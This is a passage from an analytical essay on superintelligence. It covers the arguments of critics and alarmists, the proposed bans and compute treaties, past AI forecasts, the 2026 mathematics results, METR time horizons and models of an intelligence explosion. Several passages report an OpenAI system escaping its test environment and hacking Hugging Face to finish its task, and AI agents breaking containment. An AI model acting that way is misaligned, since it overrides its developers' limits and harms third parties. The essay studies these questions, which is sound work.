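6. Whatever its goals, such a mind would want to improve itself, and could do so again and again.

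Cegłowski finds the early premises easy to accept, but according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he considers the whole scenario silly and "full of unwarranted assumptions". Like Kelly, he denies that intelligence is a quantity anyone can increase. He also observes that even Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, though people get cats to the vet without persuading them.

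The list is a useful guide to one version of the argument, in which a machine rapidly improves itself. The three steps above don't require this. If human engineers used ordinary research to build a system far more capable than themselves, they would have the same trouble specifying its objective and correcting it, so someone can reject the sixth premise and still be alarmed. The list also doesn't include a separate premise that the machine's goals would be wrong, though the argument depends mostly on that claim.

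Many of Cegłowski's other complaints are about the people who hold the belief, whom he accuses of inventing a religion for programmers. *Response to Cegłowski on Superintelligence* (2017) counts 22 criticisms in the talk and classes half of them as "outside-view", meaning they judge the idea by signs such as how it looks and who believes it. It accepts that such signs are useful up to a point, but names Russell, Hinton and several other leading researchers as evidence that the idea doesn't look bad.

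Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory, as an idea "completely inaccessible to experiment". The comparison was reasonable in 2016. By 2026 researchers could run experiments on how systems pursue objectives, but nobody could safely test a system able to overpower its testers. Cegłowski opened the talk with physicists at Los Alamos, who worked out before the first atomic test that it would not set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and that seems a better argument for delay than for worrying less.

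Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic effects at Stanford, published *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in Persuasion in July 2026. He says the fear rests on three "pillars": that intelligence is measurable, that AI systems will improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals independent of their instructions. He rejects all three. Against the third, he cites the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI system. Once free of its test environment, the AI finished its assigned task and reported the results instead of pursuing goals of its own. Kaplan concludes that any disaster would be the fault of whoever gave the instructions.

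But Russell and MIRI fear a machine that carries out its instructions too well, by means its makers would have forbidden had they thought of them. Their argument doesn't require a machine that abandons its instructions. OpenAI got an attack on another company that it had not asked for, because the attack helped with the task. Kaplan would call this a bug, a failure to carry out people's intentions faithfully. Russell and MIRI could accept the word, and would add that nobody knows how to remove such bugs from a system more capable than its programmers.

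### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a text of about 30 words. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter.

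The signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a papal adviser on AI. They also differ about the goal. The actor Stephen Fry says there is "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence, while Bengio writes about how to advance towards it safely. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. So a signature shows that someone opposes building superintelligence now, but not whether they would still object if the two conditions were met.

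In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. That would include anyone who wanted only modest rules, so the 64% is a much better measure of support for the Statement.

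### Whether anyone has to build it

In *AGI* (September 2026), Jonathan Rowson, a writer who says he is not "a tech guy", finds it ironic that AGI safety depends on teaching AI to choose the right goals when people chose the wrong goal for AI by deciding to build AGI. He can't see which of the world's big problems, outside medicine, come from a lack of general intelligence. He blames greed, delusion, status-seeking and bad incentives, and thinks more intelligence would probably amplify them.

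Rowson overstates this by calling it a self-contradiction. The goal people give a machine is different from the goal researchers set for their field, and a laboratory could get the first right but the second wrong by building an obedient AGI that the world would have been better off without. The irony does raise a fair question about trust, because the companies that would choose the machine's goals have already chosen AGI as their own. Rowson also thinks their plan is circular, since they hope to use AGI to work out how to align AGI. He compares them to someone who says, "If we had ham, we could have ham and eggs, if we had eggs."

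In November 2026 Alexandr Wang attacked the argument, often made by defenders of the laboratories, that superintelligence will come whatever any one laboratory does, even though he runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. He was responding to a mathematician at Anthropic who said he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Wang also accused his industry of "a particular form of lazy thinking", which treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. After an outcry he repeated that "this path is not inevitable".

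Meta, Wang's employer, expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. As evidence of restraint, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed a model called Muse for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. Meta can do both and still pursue superintelligence. In an August essay, Zuckerberg said the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He thinks spreading the technology widely would keep power in balance. MIRI would say that nobody can share out a superintelligence, because building one does not give the builder control of it.

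Wang is right that anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable needs to argue for it. A single company may be unable to prevent it by stopping, since its rivals would carry on, but all the companies together could decide not to build it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence for good but can slow its development, and proposes delaying it until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Whether they agreed to stop or to delay, companies that don't trust one another would need some outside authority to hold them to the agreement.

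### Banning what does not exist

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to be that authority. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that they could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs a large industrial base. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Member countries would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone else who tried to build it. Miotti wants governments to act soon, because better algorithms and smaller chips could eventually make such projects too small to detect.

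Miotti is encouraged that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The nuclear record is less encouraging if the aim is to stop anyone from building a technology at all. India, Pakistan and North Korea all carried out their first nuclear tests after the nonproliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to these countries, but by Miotti's own account it might not survive a single superintelligence.

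The subtitle of Kaplan's reply, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," is false if taken literally. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit before any had done so. An early ban also has an advantage, because no business or army yet depends on what it forbids.

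Kaplan's more serious point is that no test separates a superintelligent system from the ones people already use, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. Unlike a warhead in orbit, superintelligence is hard to define, as a bill in the US Congress shows. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most definitions of AGI require it to match people, and some scholars think current systems already do. A court that agreed with them might find that the bill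 had banned products already on sale.

The bill also prohibits "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction or to modify the system's own functions. Inspectors could test for these abilities in existing systems. But many ordinary chatbots can deceive people in some circumstances, so this rule might cover much more than its sponsors want.

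Another approach is to regulate something inspectors can count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system developed with more than an agreed amount of computing. A Senate bill, S. 2938, classes a system as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. This kind of limit doesn't require anyone to define intelligence, just as a speed limit doesn't define dangerous driving. Speed limits catch some safe drivers, but everyone knows what the rule is.

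Kaplan objects that satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence, streaming films or processing online orders. That is true, and inspectors would have the same problem. Scher (2025), who argues for a treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, admits that benign and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart. But Kaplan doesn't address the other half of Miotti's plan, which is to track the specialised chips from the few companies that make them.

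A computing limit would also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then what takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to ban the same systems, and each reduction would bring more laboratories and more harmless work under the ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues promise to preserve access to current, safe applications of AI, but that would become harder as the limit fell.

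## Is progress leading to superhuman general ability?

A treaty to ban superintelligence and a laboratory devoted to building it would both be pointless if today's methods could not come close to producing it. Enthusiasts and sceptics have been making forecasts about this with specific dates for almost seventy years, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

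### Forecasts that have come due

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both attended the Dartmouth summer, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took until 1997 to come true. On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine as generally intelligent as an ordinary adult by 1978 at the latest, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

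The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought these forecasters were wrong about more than dates. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that by their reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The climber gets higher with every branch, but he can't climb past the top of the tree. Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day, which did well on small, tidy puzzles but failed on anything larger. However, he underestimated how far such methods could go. He had been scornful of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one called Mac Hack.

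Brooks has probably kept the most careful record of any sceptic. He published a long list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored himself on them every January since.

| Brooks's forecast | His date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Deep learning became far more dominant |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models took over, but they are deep learning |
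| A laboratory chatbot that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | Not before 2023 | About right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo ran them in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | Not before 2030 | Not yet due |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Not yet due |

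Some of Brooks's predictions are hard to score. Remote staff sometimes help Waymo's cars, so he could reasonably say they aren't quite what he meant by driverless. His caution about robots may yet prove justified. But his list doesn't include machines proving theorems, which was the biggest surprise.

LeCun made a more specific claim on a podcast in January 2022. He said that no system trained purely on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

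Enthusiasts have also kept making wrong predictions. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and few people would say that it was by April 2026. On narrower questions, though, recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious, including those of people who measure AI for a living. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, made predictions for 2026. By early March, Cotra thought the ones about software already looked far too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, forecasters expected one in 2035.

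Early optimists predicted advances decades too early, and recent sceptics have often predicted them years too late. This record helps show whose dates to trust, but it doesn't settle Dreyfus's objection, because progress can be faster than anyone expected and still not lead to superhuman general ability.

### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known attempt to show that language models are such a tree is an argument LeCun was making in 2023. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. Suppose each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. Then the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is:

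P(right) = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 50-step answer is right about 61% of the time (0.99^50), and a 500-step answer about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). With a lower error rate, accuracy still falls toward zero, but over longer answers. LeCun concluded that the fault was built into this kind of model and that no amount of training would remove it.

The arithmetic is correct, and treating errors as independent and equally likely at every step is an acceptable simplification. The assumption that failed is that nobody, including the model, ever corrects a mistake. Programmers make errors constantly but still finish long programs, because they run the code, see it fail and fix it. AI agents now do the same. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but fixes 95% of those errors, an error remains in one step in 2,000, and the agent completes a 500-step task 78% of the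 time. If it fixes 99% of them, it succeeds 95% of the time.

A developer can also get around the problem without correcting errors along the way. If a model tries the whole 500-step task 500 times, with a 0.7% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 96%. A perfect checker would then identify a successful attempt.

But the checker has to be very good. About three of those 500 attempts would be right. If the checker accepted just 1% of the 497 wrong ones, it would approve more wrong answers (about five) than right ones. LeCun's argument therefore still has force where mistakes are hard to detect, but very little where a computer can check the answer for certain. The results from 2026 seem largely to fit this pattern.

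### Mathematics and physics in 2026

Mathematics has the best way to check work. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the ones before.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down after a smooth start. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The 166-page proof built on an approach that two human mathematicians had pioneered, and OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for it.

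The next month OpenAI released results on 372 major open problems at once, 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had put to its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so OpenAI did not spend as much on each one as it had in September.

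Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that in 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this pattern to what is now called the zeta function. The hypothesis is about where that function equals zero, which limits how irregular the primes can be. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, probably more than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement that they had "full confidence"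 in the proof. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He is answering the suspicion that AI companies publicise whichever famous problems happen to suit their systems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis from early December, addresses the same suspicion by fixing the list of problems first. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

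*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) is a smaller but cleaner test, in theoretical physics. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. All the problems were well defined and had a single final answer, so the test did not measure the ability to choose which calculations are worth doing.

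### Old techniques or new theory

The sceptics' main reply about mathematics is that AI recombines what people already know. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the summer's results were less novel than they looked. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* sorts AI's advances into two kinds. In some, the AI system found a counterexample to a rule people had been trying to prove. In the others, it solved a problem with a known technique that experts on the problem hadn't known of or hadn't thought to use.

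Counterexamples are a poor explanation. They made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples accounted for about a fifth of those AI had resolved, compared with a quarter of those people had resolved over the past decade.

The point about known techniques is better supported. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first thoughts after the October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, recognised a favourite trick of his own in solutions by OpenAI's model to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

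Sauer's example supports both sides. The model used his technique, so it invented no new theory there. But seeing that one technique applies to two unrelated problems is a large part of what makes a mathematician good, and a system that has read every field can do this on a scale no person can. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a benchmark of open problems, says that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that building new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. That judgment may need revising after Riemann, but a proof in Lean is hard to read, so learning which of its ideas are new can take much longer than confirming that it is correct.

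### METR's time horizons

Beyond mathematics, METR has the most widely quoted measure of progress across many practical tasks, though most of them involve software. METR gives the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which that chance is 50%.

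In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with a little over every six months from 2019 to 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

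An agent with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a 27-hour task, so it can't necessarily be left alone for that long. Assume for simplicity that the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. For an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, the task must then be under seven hours long, and for a 99% chance it must be about 16 minutes long. METR's fitted curves differ in detail, but they also show that tasks must be much shorter when the required reliability is higher.

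The longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. In February 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. She decided in March that this was much too low, but November's figure of 27 hours is close to it. The newer tasks are harder, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, which is a reason to trust the direction of the trend more than any single point on it.

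In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks this picture of progress is misleading. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's work with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models in September is almost 27 hours. The ratios he reports imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When he compares the same models, the extrapolated horizons are still 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

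This is the most serious evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of general ability, but it should be interpreted cautiously. Naam's benchmark figures are reconstructions from a separate index, not METR's own measurements. Employees also ask for things that can't be done. If one request in six were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the simple curve above, this alone would make its horizon look six times shorter, which is still far less than the 33-fold difference. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on work that employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

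### Where nobody can check the answer

Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, but it is much harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or takes years to show. LeCun's argument is most likely to hold for those tasks, if it holds for any, and METR has begun to investigate whether it does.

In one of METR's newer tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both findings come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kapoor told the magazine that he wasn't surprised. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier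 were "clearly below the bar".

Writing is another weakness, and nobody has found a mechanical test for good prose. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone and has no interest in belittling it, calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

Models also differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. The firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and allows them to decline. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm counts how often it guessed instead of saying it didn't know.

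| Model | Share of unknown answers it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These results, from October and November 2026, suggest that reliability doesn't come automatically with intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the firm's overall index of ability, but it bluffed more often than would be acceptable from a person whose job depended on facts. The results also suggest that language models can avoid making things up, since the two Gemini models mostly did. How often a model guesses seems to depend a good deal on how its developers trained it. It is also a poor measure of how much the model knows, since a model could score 0% by declining every question.

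### Who moved the line

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, has lost patience with lists of things AI still does badly. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and most of his colleagues thought AI taking over the world was fantasy, but said they would worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium problems. Both have now happened. He accuses sceptics of a "neverending shell game", dismissing whatever AI has just done and promising to reconsider when it does the next thing. Altman had said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period of runaway change. *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) rejected this in its title. Aaronson thinks the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". For example, he still unloads his own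 dishwasher but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

The charge applies to people who accepted those tests and now dismiss them, but not to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor never said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would refute them, and Goldfeder and colleagues expected machines to beat people at mathematics.

Changing a test for general intelligence after a machine passes it can also be honest. Many researchers in the 1950s thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play championship chess. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, and the right response was to stop using chess as a test. A sceptic might similarly say we learned in 2026 that much more of mathematics than anyone supposed can be done with search, wide reading and a perfect checker. That may be true, but someone who has already revised the test once should say in advance what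 the new test is.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. By general intelligence they mean broad competence with enough depth in each area. They don't require perfection or a human-like way of thinking. They also don't require every ability, since no person has them all.

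Their standard for calling a model "general" is fair, and models have become much stronger since they wrote. But it is a far lower standard than superintelligence, and they don't claim otherwise. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether AI will surpass the best people at nearly everything or only at tasks where machines can practise and have their answers checked.

### Many superhuman skills or one general ability

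The best sceptical reading of the record seems to be that AI systems acquired each superhuman skill because developers found a way to mark the answers and then trained on huge numbers of examples. This is consistent with every result above. AI systems do have superhuman skill at proving theorems, at many kinds of programming and at well-defined calculation, and the list will grow. But a system made this way could have a thousand superhuman skills and still have no general ability that carries over to a new one.

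The alternative is that training on checkable problems builds general habits, such as breaking problems down, noticing errors and trying another approach, which transfer to work nobody can check. Yudkowsky takes an intermediate position, arguing that the methods of the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes AI research. If they generalise no further, the result could be extraordinarily powerful and dangerous without being superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his definition covers virtually all domains of human interest, and these include plenty that nobody can definitely test.

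The evidence so far could be explained by either a shared general ability or separate training in each field. Either could produce a single model that handles physics, software and proteins. Models have also improved at designing evaluations, which suggests transfer, but they are still only borderline competent at it, and laboratories may have begun training them for such tasks directly.

Researchers could test whether progress is leading to superhuman general ability by giving a model work its developers have not trained it for, where success is real but slow or hard to measure, such as picking research directions, interpreting a disputed historical source or designing METR's evaluations. Experts would compare the results with those of the best people in each field, without knowing which were which, and where possible check them against events a few years later. If the model consistently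 did better across several unrelated fields, the sceptical reading would be very hard to maintain. More theorems won't settle the question. Even a proof that needed the new theory Epoch AI is waiting for would show only that AI can be original in mathematics, where proofs can be checked perfectly.

The sceptics' prediction is just as testable. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours becomes about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. If agents reach that horizon on checkable tasks by November 2027 but METR's researchers still find AI-designed evaluations borderline, a tenfold gain in one kind of work will have brought almost no gain in the other. That is the result to expect if the agents have a collection of separate skills. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on tasks like designing evaluations to remain hard to establish, because the judges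 disagree and each judgment takes an expert's time.

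## Can AI improve itself into superintelligence?

Much of AI research is work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster or raising a model's score on a test. If AI systems took over that work and learned to judge which ideas are worth trying, they could build their own successors. Progress would then no longer depend on how many researchers a laboratory could hire.

The largest hopes and fears about superintelligence both depend on whether AI can improve itself. Amodei hopes AI will fit up to a century of progress in biology into a decade, which would require machines far more capable than today's, and soon. MIRI's warning that developers may get only one chance to get it right is most alarming if AI systems become uncontrollable within months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage,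 so each company has a reason to remove people from the research just as it becomes harder to follow. Some critics, including Newport, dismiss the idea that AI could improve itself into superintelligence. If they are right, any superintelligence would have to come from human research, which would leave more time to react.

### Good's argument

Good's 1965 argument about ultraintelligent machines runs roughly as follows:

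1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still.
4. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A 2012 version of the argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, requires only that the machine be better than people at designing AI, because any improvement it makes to itself also improves its ability to make the next one.

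Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises without a further claim about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor 150 and the next 175, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, yet none reaches 200. Each redesign might also take longer than the one before.

### A simple model

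Let S be the capability of an AI system, measured by how much research it can do in a month. Let R be all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

S = R^r

and that AI does all the research, so R grows at a rate proportional to S. The exponent r stands for the returns to research effort. If r is 2, doubling the total research quadruples capability. If r is 0.5, doubling it raises capability by only about 41%.

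To double S, the total research R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies R by the same factor from a higher starting point, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But the AI is now working twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and with r = 0.5 it takes twice as long. The table also shows the time needed for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, if the first takes a year.

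| r | New research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

If r stayed at 2 forever, capability would become infinite after about three years and five months. No physical system can have infinite capability, so r would have to fall at some point. We can use the model to work out whether an explosion would start, but not how far it would go.

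The values 1.2 and 1.9 come from research on AI's history. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates in that range by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. All of them are above 1, so on this evidence diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. But the data are limited, and 1.2 is close to 1. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend experiments. One difficulty is that AI companies added researchers and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from each.

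### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" is the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that hardware will run into physical limits. His best-known evidence is that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

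Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, though. Even with r = 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the researchers have become twice as fast. The acceleration stops only if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the one before. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last, which corresponds to an r of nearly 5.

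Thorstad's better argument is that a computer with twice as many transistors isn't twice as intelligent. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in playing strength. This is a good reason not to use the figure for chips as S in the model, since S has to measure research. The implications for AI research are less clear, because the result depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Each fixed gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating could look explosive if we measured the odds instead.

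### The rest of the economy

Vinding objects that machines have been helping to build better machines for a long time. He cites Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel's engineers used computers to design faster chips, which made their own computers faster and the next design easier. Intel was in this sense a superhuman intelligence that improved itself, but its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that even Intel was a tiny part of the system that improved its products, since it depended on the whole world economy for materials, tools and power. If a million times as many programmers suddenly started writing better AI software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. Vinding therefore treats the possibility of an intelligence explosion as basically a question about whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

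The Intel example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate, but Intel still needed its engineers however good their software became, and it could not copy them. A laboratory that automated all its research could run more copies of its best AI researcher on the same chips whenever it made the software more efficient. Vinding's limits would eventually apply to the laboratory too, but they are better evidence of where self-improvement would stop than of whether it could begin. The laboratory might make a lot of progress on its existing hardware before reaching them.

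### Waiting for experiments

How far AI could improve itself depends largely on experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster, just as it doesn't speed up a drug trial. But a better researcher might get results sooner by choosing more informative experiments or learning the same thing from smaller ones.

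Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their two models gave opposite results. In the basic model, additional labour could largely replace additional computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, additional labour was almost useless without more computing power. Which result applies depends largely on whether researchers can discover the next important method on small models or only on models as large as the best ones.

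Tasks that only people can do might have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI helps research. It can do more work with each chip, and it can take over tasks that previously needed a person. Doing more work with each chip helps much less while an essential task has to wait for a person.

### Two tests of AI as a researcher

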